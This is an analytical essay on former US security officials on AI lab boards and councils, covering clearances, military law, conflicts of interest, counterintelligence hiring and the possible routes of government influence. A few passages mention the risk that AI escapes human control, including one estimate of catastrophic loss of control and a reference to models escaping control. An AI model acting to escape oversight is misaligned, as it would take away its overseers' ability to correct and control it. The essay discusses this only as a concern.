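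A former intelligence chief on a board must still keep the government's secrets, even when they bear on the board's decisions. Suppose Nakasone knew from his time at the NSA how a foreign service steals data from companies like OpenAI. He could urge the board to spend more on security, but he could not explain why in any detail. The other directors would have to decide how far to trust a judgment they could not check. They could ask the government to brief them directly, but the government would choose what to tell them.

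A security clearance is the government's permission to see classified information. The duty to keep that information secret continues after the clearance ends. To keep their access, former officials need a government body to sponsor them, either directly or through a company that does classified work. Nobody has published a list showing which of the thirteen still hold clearances.

The government can revoke a clearance much more easily than it can punish someone for a crime. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that courts should generally not second-guess the executive branch's judgment about who can be trusted with secrets. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the clearances of dozens of former intelligence officials who had signed a 2020 letter about Hunter Biden's laptop. He later revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency, along with clearances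 at the company where Krebs worked. Courts still allow some constitutional claims. In December 2025 a district judge blocked the revocation of a clearance held by Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers.

The effect of losing a clearance depends on the post. Nakasone could still read OpenAI's board papers and vote as a director without one. But someone like Driscoll, who is meant to help product teams understand what security agencies need, might be unable to do much of the job. That gives such a person a reason to stay on good terms with the administration, even if no official ever mentions the clearance.

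### Recall and military law

As a retired military officer, Nakasone has a tie to the government that the other twelve, as far as is publicly known, do not. Retired officers of the regular armed forces who draw retirement pay remain subject to the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the armed forces, and the Pentagon can recall them to active duty. They also need official permission to take paid work from a foreign government. Driscoll served as an Army officer, but he left as a junior officer without retiring from the service, and his later position as Army secretary was civilian.

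The Pentagon has rarely used these powers against retirees for what they say in public. In 2026 it tried to use them against Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona and retired Navy captain. In November 2025 Kelly and five other Democrats in Congress had published a video telling members of the military and intelligence agencies that they could refuse illegal orders. According to States United's *Kelly v. Hegseth*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally censured Kelly and began proceedings that could have lowered his retired rank and pay. The Cato Institute, which supported Kelly in court, listed recall to active duty among the penalties he faced. Hegseth also raised the possibility of criminal prosecution.

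Kelly sued on January 12, 2026. The government relied on an established rule that members of the armed forces have weaker free speech rights than civilians because the military depends on obedience and discipline. According to ABC News (2026), the White House argued that Kelly "as a military retiree is subject to the Uniform Code of Military Justice". Judge Richard Leon disagreed that this made Kelly equivalent to a serving officer. In a *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), he granted a preliminary injunction that stopped the Pentagon from enforcing the censure or continuing its review of Kelly's rank and pay while the case goes on.

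The government appealed. The Justice Department argued that Kelly could still be disciplined even though he is no longer on active duty and has no commanding officer, News From The States reported. A department lawyer said that a "pattern of statements and conduct", not just the video, showed he meant to encourage disobedience. Kelly's lawyer replied that he had only restated a basic principle of military law.

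The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case on May 7. Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* described the judges as leaning toward Senator Kelly, while Law360's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth, et al* (2026) predicted a split decision. No appeals ruling has become public since then. If none has been issued, the latest outcome is the February injunction in Kelly's favor.

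A win for Kelly on appeal might not settle much for other retirees. Judge Florence Pan said at the hearing that the court was unlikely to decide what test applies to retired officers' speech. The panel could instead find that a precedent about a serving officer does not apply to Kelly's case. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees' Speech?*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh pointed out that Leon's opinion does not bind other courts either. He saw the case as a rare chance for an appeals court to clarify the law.

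Kelly spoke in public about military orders, which is very different from a director voting in a private board meeting. It is hard to see what military offense a retired general would commit by voting against a Pentagon contract. The risk would be greater if OpenAI got into a dispute with the Pentagon and Nakasone defended the company in public. Under the government's theory, he could face a censure and a review of his rank and pension for what he said. He also could not argue, as Kelly does, that the executive branch must not punish a senator for doing his job.

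The threat may keep retired officers quiet even if the courts eventually reject it. Forty-one retired officers and former service secretaries told the district court that many veterans were staying out of public debate for fear of reprisal. States United, which helped to represent them, reports that 73 people joined a similar brief on appeal. The signers supported Kelly, so they had an interest in making the effect look large. But they know other retired officers' worries better than almost anyone, and a director can avoid the risk by saying nothing.

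### Serving both sides at once

Most of the people covered so far have left government, but Paul Christiano was still working there when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. The Foundation described him as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department center that tests advanced AI models. CAISI evaluates OpenAI's models, and Christiano now has a say in their release as a member of the Safety and Security Committee.

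News reports disagree about his government post. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* described it in the past tense, while Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported that he had left CAISI but remained a senior technical adviser in the Commerce Department. The Foundation's account is the best guide, because the Foundation had to get the details right to describe his conflict of interest.

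According to a footnote in its announcement, Christiano is to recuse himself in his government job from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Federal conflict-of-interest law would require much of this anyway, because government employees may not work on matters that affect the finances of an organization they serve as a director, and the Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI Group. Excluding him from all evaluations is also sensible, because a poor result for an Anthropic or Google model could help OpenAI.

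Christiano's recusal, as the footnote describes it, would still let him help write testing standards for the whole industry. But such standards affect OpenAI, and the conflict-of-interest law can apply to rules aimed at a small group of companies, so a cautious ethics officer would keep him away from those too. It is then a little hard to say what he would do at a center that mainly tests AI models.

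He may also have learned through his government work how CAISI tests models, and perhaps what it found in competitors' systems. The law forbids him to pass on companies' confidential information, but he cannot forget it when the committee asks him whether a model is safe. He may, in turn, learn about a dangerous failure at OpenAI that CAISI would want to know about. As a director he must generally keep OpenAI's secrets, and the Foundation has not explained what he should do in that case.

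While he works for the government, Christiano is more restricted than Nakasone in speaking for OpenAI. Sections 203 and 205 of the criminal code also limit how current government employees may represent others before federal agencies. The U.S. Code expressly exempts retired officers who are not on active duty from both sections.

Christiano handled a similar conflict differently in 2024, when, Financial News reported, he ended his involvement with Anthropic's oversight body as he took his government job. Two years later he joined OpenAI's board and kept the job. The newspaper grouped the appointment with other moves that had led critics to accuse AI companies of trying to influence regulation. It was concerned that OpenAI might gain a voice in government, rather than that the government might gain influence over OpenAI.

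Christiano's stated reasons for joining the OpenAI board do not seem to reflect a government agenda. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at about 15 percent over the next three years. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce this to an acceptable level, and that developers should slow down if necessary. The statement does not mention his government post. A public explanation can't rule out other motives, but he had worked on this problem for years before he entered government.

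Hodges and Kuiken were also in government roles when they joined Anthropic's advisory council. Both were serving on the US-China commission, which covers exports of AI chips, a subject on which Anthropic has strong views. Neither they nor the company announced a recusal like Christiano's. The conflict is probably less serious because the commission makes recommendations and does not regulate companies, but outsiders have less information to judge it by.

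The Army has recruited in the opposite direction. In June 2025, while Driscoll was its secretary, it created Detachment 201, a unit of the Army Reserve for technology executives. It commissioned four men as lieutenant colonels:

- Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer
- Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer
- Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer
- Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, a defense software company

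They were to advise the Army for about 120 hours a year, and the Army said it would keep them off projects that could benefit their employers.

Weil thus took an officer's oath while he ran product development at a frontier lab. On duty, reservists must obey lawful orders and are subject to military law, and the government can mobilize them. This ties Weil to the state more directly than anything now ties Driscoll, who used to run the Army. But an officer's orders concern military duty, and an order about Weil's work at OpenAI, such as adding a feature to ChatGPT, would almost certainly fall outside it. A more likely effect is that an executive who spends time with soldiers starts to see their problems as his own, which was presumably what the Army wanted.

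### Does a director have to disclose loyalty to the government?

No general rule seems to protect OpenAI from a director's loyalty to the government the way Christiano's recusal protects the government from his loyalty to OpenAI.

Since 2025, Delaware company law has defined a disinterested director as one with no material interest in a transaction and no material relationship with anyone who has such an interest. A material relationship is any relationship, financial, professional or otherwise, that would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. If OpenAI's board voted on a Pentagon contract, a critic could argue that Nakasone's long career in the department was such a relationship. A court would probably require more than a past career, such as current paid work for the department.

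A retired officer's pension is not normally treated as a conflict of interest, because he receives it whatever he does as a director. But the Pentagon has tried to open a review that could cut a retired officer's pension over what he said. If the courts allowed that, a retired general voting on a contract with the Pentagon would have money at stake in keeping its leaders happy.

Even then, the Delaware rule would not force him to step aside. It mainly makes a transaction harder to challenge in court if enough disinterested directors approve it. Under the duty of loyalty, he is left to recognize the conflict himself. The published terms of OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General do not require directors to disclose ties to the government.

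Stock market rules reveal little about what these officials still owe the government. Public companies must disclose their directors' recent jobs and any large transactions between the directors and the company. Anthropic has had to follow such rules since its public share sale. The rules are meant to show investors whether a director depends on management or stands to profit from a deal, and they do not cover clearances, secrecy agreements or liability to recall. Security rules for defense contractors do address divided loyalties on a board, but they focus on influence from foreign governments.

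A company could write its own rule, for example asking directors to report any continuing government work and to abstain from votes on contracts with an agency they had left in the past few years. This would be a considerable loss for OpenAI, because Nakasone could not vote on the subject he knows best. Under a milder version, he could advise the board on such a contract but would leave the room before the vote.

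## What does a lab gain from appointing them?

The access claim is that a lab gains expertise, contacts and credibility by appointing former security officials. Labs can get much of the expertise by hiring less famous people as ordinary staff, and in 2026 they did so in large numbers. A well-known appointee does more to reassure outsiders, but can also harm the company if a new administration dislikes them.

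### Expertise against foreign spies

A thief who copies a lab's model weights gets the finished model without paying to train it. In 2024 RAND, a policy research organization, listed 38 ways to steal weights. Some rely more on people than on computers, such as bribing or threatening an employee, or getting an agent hired. Intelligence officers spend their careers using these methods or guarding against them.

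Two cases in the autumn of 2026 made the danger more concrete. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a listening device in a company conference room. Prosecutors alleged that the engineer was in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family. A month later, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia over a relationship with a woman US officials suspected of spying for China. Huang disputes that she was a Chinese agent, and Nvidia reinstated him within two weeks.

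Counterintelligence is the work of stopping foreign services from recruiting or planting people inside an organization. Ma reported how many people AI companies had hired for this work, using figures Reuters had compiled from Revelio Labs, which tracks employment. Most of the jobs paid between $200,000 and $500,000.

| Company | Hired in 2024 | Hired in 2025 | Hired in 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
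| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not reported | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not reported | Not reported | 16 |

These counts are rough, since they cover a type of job and include recruits who never worked for the government. But other reporting supports them. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation that found OpenAI had hired from the CIA and Anthropic had recruited from intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic told investors that people had applied for jobs there under false identities, and that foreign states might pressure employees after they join.

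Labs may also hire these people because they get too little help from the government. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, reported testimony from former officials that US agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology. In November, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*, wrote that some executives find the help they get from military investigators one-sided. A former officer knows how foreign intelligence services tend to approach employees, though they can't tell a lab what is in the classified files.

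All this is good evidence that labs want security expertise, but weaker evidence that they need it on their boards. Someone has to vet applicants, read access logs and investigate colleagues, and part-time directors don't do that work. Anthropic has no former security official on its board, yet it has hired more counterintelligence staff than OpenAI. Its advisory council includes Luber, who used to run cybersecurity at the NSA, but the council's stated tasks don't include protecting Anthropic's own systems.

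Nakasone's expertise is still useful to OpenAI in narrower ways. He can judge whether the security team is any good, and he can press for more money when executives would rather spend it on products. He may also help with recruitment. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, told Reuters that there were too few experienced people to meet demand, and Nakasone, as a former NSA director, presumably knows many of them.

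### Knowing how the government buys

Selling to the Pentagon is harder than selling to a bank. Officials start planning budgets about two years ahead, so an office that likes a product may have no money for it, or money only for research. To do classified work, a company needs a facility clearance, and a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. The company must then get clearances for its top executive and its security officer, formally exclude uncleared directors from classified information, and run its software on networks that the government has approved.

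Former officials can guide colleagues through this process even while post-employment restrictions stop them from approaching the government themselves.

Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) argued that contracts are the main reason for the recent hiring. It described work for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies as a lifeline for AI companies whose market values were at risk of falling. The companies were therefore poaching former agency chiefs, who could both win contracts and reassure the administration. The Financial Times reported the same month that labs hire from intelligence to keep spies out. The two accounts are compatible because there is little overlap between the former agency chiefs who help win contracts and the people who vet job applicants.

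"Lifeline" seems too strong for what is known about the contracts. OpenAI's Pentagon contract of June 2025 was worth at most $200 million, while the company's revenue that year was about $13 billion. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract with the same ceiling before it announced its advisory council, so the council cannot have won it. Google and xAI also received such contracts, as Tom's Hardware noted, though neither had a comparable council. Labs evidently did not need to appoint former security chiefs to get their first large defense contracts, but they may need them more for later classified work.

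Labs also want more than contracts from the government. Tom's Hardware suggested that Anthropic's council might bring the company priority access to scarce chips and a direct role in shaping public-sector AI standards. Those could be worth far more than $200 million to a company whose growth depends on computing power, but it would be hard to trace a decision about chips to an adviser's influence.

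### Two theories of why companies bring outsiders in

*The External Control of Organizations* (1978), by the management scholars Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, explains such appointments through resource dependence theory. A company depends on other bodies for things they control, such as loans, permits or orders. One way to manage this dependence is to put someone connected to those bodies on its board. Pfeffer and Salancik expected four benefits from this: advice, a channel for information, commitments of support, and legitimacy.

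The theory fits the labs fairly well. The US government buys their products, controls exports of the chips they use, and can regulate them or sue them. As the labs came to depend on it more, they appointed more people who had worked for it. The theory also explains why the OpenAI Foundation appointed two finance executives in 2026, when OpenAI needed enormous sums for data centers. It fits Google and Microsoft less well, because they also depend on the government but are not known to have a former security chief on the parent company's board. Both have sold to government agencies for many years, so perhaps their sales staff already have the contacts they need.

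Pfeffer and Salancik also warned that a company gives up some of its independence when it forms such links. The sociologist Philip Selznick had studied this loss of independence three decades earlier in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). The book examines the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that built dams and made fertilizer in the American South. Selznick called the agency's strategy co-optation, which means taking outsiders into an organization's leadership to win support or ward off a threat.

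Selznick distinguished two forms:

- In **formal co-optation**, an organization gives outsiders a visible role and some of the responsibility, but keeps the decisions for itself. The TVA did this with local farmers' associations, which helped to run its fertilizer program.
- In **informal co-optation**, an organization shares actual decisions with a group that is strong enough to hurt it, usually without admitting this in public. The TVA did this with the region's agricultural colleges and their ally, the Farm Bureau, a lobby in which better-off farmers had the most say.

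The second arrangement won the TVA powerful allies and changed its policies. The agency sided with the colleges against other federal farm programs and largely gave up its plan to keep wide strips of public land around its reservoirs.

Anthropic's advisory council looks like formal co-optation, since its members have a public role and no vote. Nakasone's seat doesn't fit either form neatly, because OpenAI announced it publicly but it comes with real power over model releases.

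If the labs resemble the TVA, the access claim and the influence claim could both be true, because a powerful body that gives its support will expect something in return. But the colleges and the Farm Bureau could help or harm the TVA for as long as the arrangement lasted, whereas Nakasone no longer runs the NSA and cannot promise its support or threaten to withdraw it. OpenAI gained his knowledge and reputation by appointing him, but made no known bargain with the NSA. The comparison works better for Christiano, who was still in government when he joined, although his recusal is meant to prevent such a bargain.

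### Credibility, and the case of Theranos

Few customers or investors can check a lab's security themselves, so they look for someone who seems to have checked it already. The Associated Press's *OpenAI just beefed up its security credibility* (2024) discussed Nakasone's appointment in the context of the previous November's upheaval, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and was replaced after he returned. Anthropic made a similar appeal to investors when it put the trustees' national security expertise on the cover of its prospectus.

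Nakasone's name can also make people distrust the lab. Roytburg (2024) reported the reaction of Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked NSA documents in 2013: "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products." Snowden is not a typical customer, but a foreign company worried about American surveillance might well share his distrust, while a defense ministry would be more likely to find Nakasone reassuring.

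Appointing former officials can also give a company credibility it hasn't earned, as it did at Theranos. Elizabeth Holmes founded the company in 2003, and it claimed to run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. By 2014 its board included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger; a former defense secretary, William Perry; a retired Marine general, James Mattis; a retired admiral, Gary Roughead; and two former senators. The board had physicians but little or no expertise in laboratory testing.

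These names helped bring in money. Kissinger's lawyer, Daniel Mosley, testified at Holmes's trial that he had put about $6 million into the company. He also introduced it to several of the richest families in the United States. Mosley had no way to test the machines himself.

The directors did not check the product either. Shultz's grandson Tyler, who worked at Theranos, warned him that the tests were unreliable, but Shultz believed Holmes. In October 2015 the Wall Street Journal revealed that the company was running most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines. Holmes then moved most of the elder statesmen to a "board of counselors" with no vote. In 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors.

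One of Holmes's false claims to investors, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, was that US forces had used Theranos's technology in Afghanistan. Mattis had led American forces in the region and had wanted to try the machines there, so he was well placed to correct the claim if he knew about it. A director's expertise therefore helps only if the director sees what the company is telling others. Even if directors had discovered the deception, they would have struggled to remove Holmes, because she controlled nearly all the shareholder votes.

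Theranos was an extreme case, and there is no evidence of comparable fraud at OpenAI or Anthropic. Nakasone's expertise is far more relevant to OpenAI than Kissinger's was to blood tests, and he serves on a committee that can halt a release. His presence should reassure outsiders somewhat about theft and hacking, but much less about whether a model will behave safely, because he has to rely on colleagues such as Kolter and Christiano to judge that. The names on Anthropic's council are no evidence that its models will behave safely, since reviewing models is not one of the council's tasks.

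### When an appointee becomes a liability

A former official's reputation can also count against a company, and the company has little control over when this happens. SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, had hired Chris Krebs as its chief intelligence and public policy officer. As the first head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), he must have looked like an ideal hire. President Trump had fired him from CISA in 2020 after he vouched for the security of that year's election. The Record's *Trump orders probe of former CISA Director Chris Krebs over alleged censorship* noted that SentinelOne had announced a partnership with CISA in July 2024.

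On April 9, 2025, Trump revoked Krebs's clearance and ordered an investigation of his time in government. He also told agencies to suspend the clearances of people at "entities associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne", pending a review. Krebs resigned from SentinelOne a week later, saying the fight was his, not the company's. Reuters' *Cybersecurity industry falls silent as Trump turns ire on SentinelOne* (2025) found that other companies in the industry offered SentinelOne little public support.

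The direct damage to SentinelOne seems to have been small. CRN's *Trump Revokes Security Clearance For Former CISA Director Chris Krebs* quoted the company as saying that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and that it expected no material effect. A lab with a large classified business would be far more exposed, because the staff who install and maintain its models on secret networks could not do their jobs without clearances. The word "associated" in Trump's order could also plausibly cover a company that had Krebs on an advisory council, so giving him a post without power might not have protected it.

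Companies can challenge such orders in court. Trump issued one against the law firm WilmerHale, partly for employing Robert Mueller, who led the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. A federal judge struck it down in May 2025, and the government appealed. But a lawsuit takes months and sets the company against a customer it was trying to please, which may be why few government suppliers sue.

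Microsoft's experience with Lisa Monaco was milder. Trump had revoked her clearance in March 2025, four months before Microsoft hired her, so the company knew it was taking a risk. In September he demanded on social media that Microsoft dismiss her, calling her a threat to national security and mentioning the company's large government contracts. Microsoft declined to comment and did not announce her dismissal. A company as large as Microsoft can ignore such a demand, at least for a while, because many agencies could not easily do without its software.

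Hiring officials from one party's administration can make a lab look allied with that party, even if it chose them for what they know. In 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, objected that leading AI officials from the Biden administration had gone to work for Anthropic. One of them, Tarun Chhabra, had worked on technology at the National Security Council and joined Anthropic to lead its national security policy.

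Progressive critics object to the same hires for a different reason. In August 2026, the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, began publishing a list of former Biden officials in the industry, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026). In *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, published in the group's newsletter, Dardari (2026) argued that the hires help companies get weak regulation and lucrative contracts. Such a list establishes who moved where, but other evidence is needed to show that the moves produced a particular rule or contract.

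### Does hiring from both parties work as insurance?

Labs have tried to reduce the political risk by recruiting from both parties. Anthropic described its council as "bipartisan" when announcing it, and in 2026 its trustees appointed a director, Chris Liddell, who had worked in the first Trump White House. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* that OpenAI had put Dean Ball, one of the main writers of President Trump's AI Action Plan, in charge of a new policy team. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) described three more hires with ties to both parties, including Jessica Schumer, an Obama administration official and the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader.

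Appointing people with ties to both parties probably protects a lab against ordinary changes of government, because whichever party wins an election, the lab has someone who knows the new officials and can explain what they want. A council member also costs little and can leave quietly.

Appointing officials from both parties gives a lab much less protection in a personal or policy dispute. Krebs was a Republican whom Trump had appointed, but his party affiliation did not protect him or SentinelOne. Anthropic's council had several Republicans, including two who had run agencies or departments under Trump, when the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk in 2026. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company was still warning investors months later that its views on AI safety could bring political retaliation. The council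 might have kept matters from getting worse, but no public evidence shows that it did.

The comparison to insurance is also slightly misleading, because the gains from a popular appointee do not cancel the losses from an unpopular one. Trump's order covered everyone with a clearance at SentinelOne, whatever their politics. A company with eleven prominent advisers has more friends in Washington than a company with one, but also more people whom a future president might want to punish.

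## How could the state's preferences reach a lab through them?

The influence claim rests on four premises:

1. The official still holds the state's preferences after leaving government.
2. Those preferences differ from what the lab would want anyway.
3. The post gives the official real influence over the lab.
4. Some decisions therefore come out differently.

All four premises have to be true for the claim to hold. If each had a 70 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the whole claim would have only about a 24 percent chance. The last premise is the hardest to support, because the government has many other ways to get what it wants from a lab.

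### What Nakasone's critics said

Edward Snowden saw OpenAI's appointment of a former NSA director as a threat to privacy. The day after the announcement, he wrote that there was "only one reason" to put an NSA director on a board and called the choice a "willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth" (Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI's decision to put a former NSA director*). He did not state the reason, but he hinted strongly at it a day later when he warned that AI, combined with two decades of mass surveillance data, would put "truly terrible powers in the hands of an unaccountable few" (The Decoder, *Edward Snowden warns against ChatGPT and OpenAI*).

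Snowden was right about what the NSA would want from AI. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief predicted in September 2026 that AI would do tasks that take days or weeks "much faster". But the NSA can buy AI for this purpose without an ally on OpenAI's board. The government can also use court orders and surveillance law to obtain users' data from American companies. A director who secretly passed on customers' data would take a large legal risk to supply information the NSA could often get legally.

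Stavroula Pabst made a broader criticism in Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favors a less military foreign policy. Large technology firms had won military and intelligence contracts with ceilings of at least $53 billion between 2019 and 2022, and Pabst thought OpenAI wanted a share. This argument is a version of the access claim. Pabst also argued that the appointment seemed likely to "normalize AI's militarization". OpenAI's rules forbade customers to use its products for communications surveillance, but Pabst doubted the rules would "hold water" with a former head of the NSA on the board, given the agency's history of illegally spying on Americans.

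The doubt about the surveillance rule is a claim about influence that people can check, because OpenAI publishes its usage policies. Pabst also cites OpenAI's removal of its ban on military uses, but that happened some months before Nakasone joined, so he could not have caused it as a director. The removal may instead show that the company had already changed direction and then chose a director who suited its plans.

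OpenAI does not seem to have answered either critic directly. Its closest thing to a reply is its original announcement, which predates both criticisms. In it, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said Nakasone's experience in areas like cybersecurity would help guide the company toward its mission. Nakasone said that OpenAI's dedication to this mission "aligns closely with my own values and experience in public service". If so, his preferences did not conflict with the company's, but Snowden could accept all of this and still find it alarming.

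### How strong is each premise?

Long service is the best reason to think that officials keep the state's preferences. Nakasone spent 38 years in the military, and people who rise to lead an agency usually believe in its work. He was also still working in the field when he joined OpenAI, as founding director of a university institute on national defense, according to Vanderbilt University's *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024).

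The best objection is that an agency often has no single preference for an official to bring to a lab. The NSA, for example, spies on foreign systems and defends American ones. When it finds a flaw in widely used software, its spies have a reason to keep the flaw secret, while its defenders have a reason to tell the manufacturer. The government has a formal process for deciding such cases because its agencies disagree about them. Nakasone was responsible for both kinds of work, so he could sincerely argue for either side.

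Evidence that the state and the labs want different things became public in December 2026. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that at least three companies had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. The administration probably would not have asked if it had expected the labs to stop on their own.

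On many other subjects, though, the labs already agree with security officials. When Fontaine became a trustee, Anthropic quoted Dario Amodei as saying he had "long believed" that democratic nations should keep their lead in responsible AI development. In 2023, two years before Fontaine arrived, Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gave "nation-state level security" for future models as an example of what the Trust could push the company's leaders to ensure. A lab with these views will tend to pick officials who share them, so the two will agree on a good deal without either having influenced the other.

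The case for real influence is strongest for Nakasone, who has a vote on a committee that can stop a release. He may also have more influence than his one vote gives him, since nobody else on OpenAI's board has run an intelligence agency and directors tend to defer to a colleague who knows the subject. But they have little reason to defer to him on other subjects, such as whether a model might escape human control. The case is weak for the advisory council, which has no votes and no known right to information.

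There is very little direct evidence that these officials changed any decision. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has delayed models, but nobody outside the company knows whether Nakasone's vote mattered. Companies with no known appointees of this kind have made similar concessions to the government, which further weakens the case for influence. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* describes agreements that let CAISI test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, sometimes with weaker safeguards and in classified settings.

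The earlier agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the center in 2024 are weak evidence of their officials' influence. Anthropic signed about a year before it formed its advisory council, and Nakasone had only recently joined OpenAI. A simpler explanation is that all five labs wanted good relations with the government.

### Security institutions and the administration in office

"The state's preferences" can mean the lasting outlook of the security agencies or the policies and quarrels of the administration in office. The agencies favor secrecy, want to see new technology early, and are determined to stay ahead of China and Russia. The administration's orders can change within weeks. An appointee may bring the agencies' outlook into a lab while opposing what the president wants.

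The White House and the NSA seem to have wanted different things in June 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported that the restrictions had cut off some NSA users from one of Anthropic's most capable models. Two months later, the agency's deputy director said that it wanted access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. An adviser who had urged Anthropic that June to keep the model available to the whole NSA would probably have been speaking for the agency and against the White House.

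Nakasone's career also fits the institutional version better. Trump picked him to lead the NSA in 2018, and he stayed on under Biden (ABC News, *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*). In 2026 he publicly criticized the Pentagon over its dispute with Anthropic. Driscoll left office after reported tension with Hegseth. Anthropic's council draws members from both parties.

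This makes it much more plausible that the appointees bring the habits of security agencies than the administration's orders. It also means that a public quarrel with the president does not clear an appointee of the critics' charge, since Snowden's complaint was about an agency that had spied on people under presidents of both parties.

An administration can still threaten to take away the security clearances of appointees who disagree with it, but this works better for keeping a director quiet than for getting one to argue convincingly for a policy.

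### Five routes into a decision

The most obvious route is for a serving official to call Nakasone and ask him to support something. The post-employment restrictions would not forbid the call, but his duty of loyalty would limit how he could act on the request. The agency would usually do better to approach the executives.

The administration took its request about codebreaking to the labs themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google reported progress to the NSA and CAISI. interstice (2026), who reposted VandeHei's article on the forum LessWrong, highlighted its report that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. An agency that can do this has little need for a director's help. A director would be more useful to it after executives had refused a request, because a board can overrule them.

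A former official who shares the state's outlook can bring its preferences to a lab without any contact with the government. A former intelligence chief, for example, may prefer secrecy to publication because secrecy served him well for decades. Part of Driscoll's job at OpenAI is to spread such an outlook among the company's teams. OpenAI also wants him to support "the buildout of democratic AI", a phrase that would fit in a government strategy paper.

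This seems the most likely of the routes, but it runs through staff as well as boards and councils. Insurance Journal (2026) noted that Elizabeth Kelly, a Biden adviser who had led the government's AI testing institute, now works at Anthropic. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who leads Anthropic's relations with governments, once served on the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, as Anthropic mentioned when it hired him. Much of the outlook would remain among the staff even if every director and adviser with a security background resigned.

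Officials can also influence a board by how they describe threats. Suppose Nakasone tells his colleagues that a foreign service is likely to steal a model within months. They would be unable to check the warning, because his secrecy duties would prevent him from sharing the evidence. He might exaggerate without meaning to, because someone who has spent years reading reports of attacks tends to expect more attacks.

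An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 probably makes this route more important. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the order directs the NSA to run a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and that developers may not learn the results. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that a company "can't see or contest" the benchmark. A board that learned only that its model had crossed a secret threshold would naturally ask a former NSA director what that meant. OpenAI's security staff could correct him if he were wrong about the company's own systems, but they would know less than he does about how the agency thinks.

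Staff may also adjust their plans to what they expect an official to accept. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. A research manager who expects Nakasone to object to a paper on hacking might never propose publishing it. Nakasone would then have changed the outcome without speaking, voting or even knowing about the paper. This influence is hard to establish because the manager may have been thinking of the Pentagon as a customer, or of the NSA as a regulator, and would have dropped the paper whoever sat on the board.

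Finally, a former official who never mentions the government can still change decisions by occupying a seat that someone with a different outlook would have filled. This is hard to test at OpenAI, which has kept adding directors, so it isn't clear that Nakasone's appointment kept anyone else off the board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a better test because Anthropic designed it with five seats.

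### Who lost seats on Anthropic's Trust?

| Date | Trustees | Had served or advised the US government on security |
|---|---|---|
| At the 2023 announcement | Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah, Paul Christiano, Zach Robinson | 1 of 5 (Matheny) |
| May 2024 | Bahl, Shah, Robinson | 0 of 3 |
| July 2025 | Bahl, Shah, Robinson, Fontaine | 1 of 4 (Fontaine) |
| February 2026 | Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar | 2 of 3 (Fontaine, Cuéllar) |
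| November 2026 | Shah, Fontaine, Ben Bernanke, Christopher Stubbs | 2 of 4 (Fontaine, Stubbs) |

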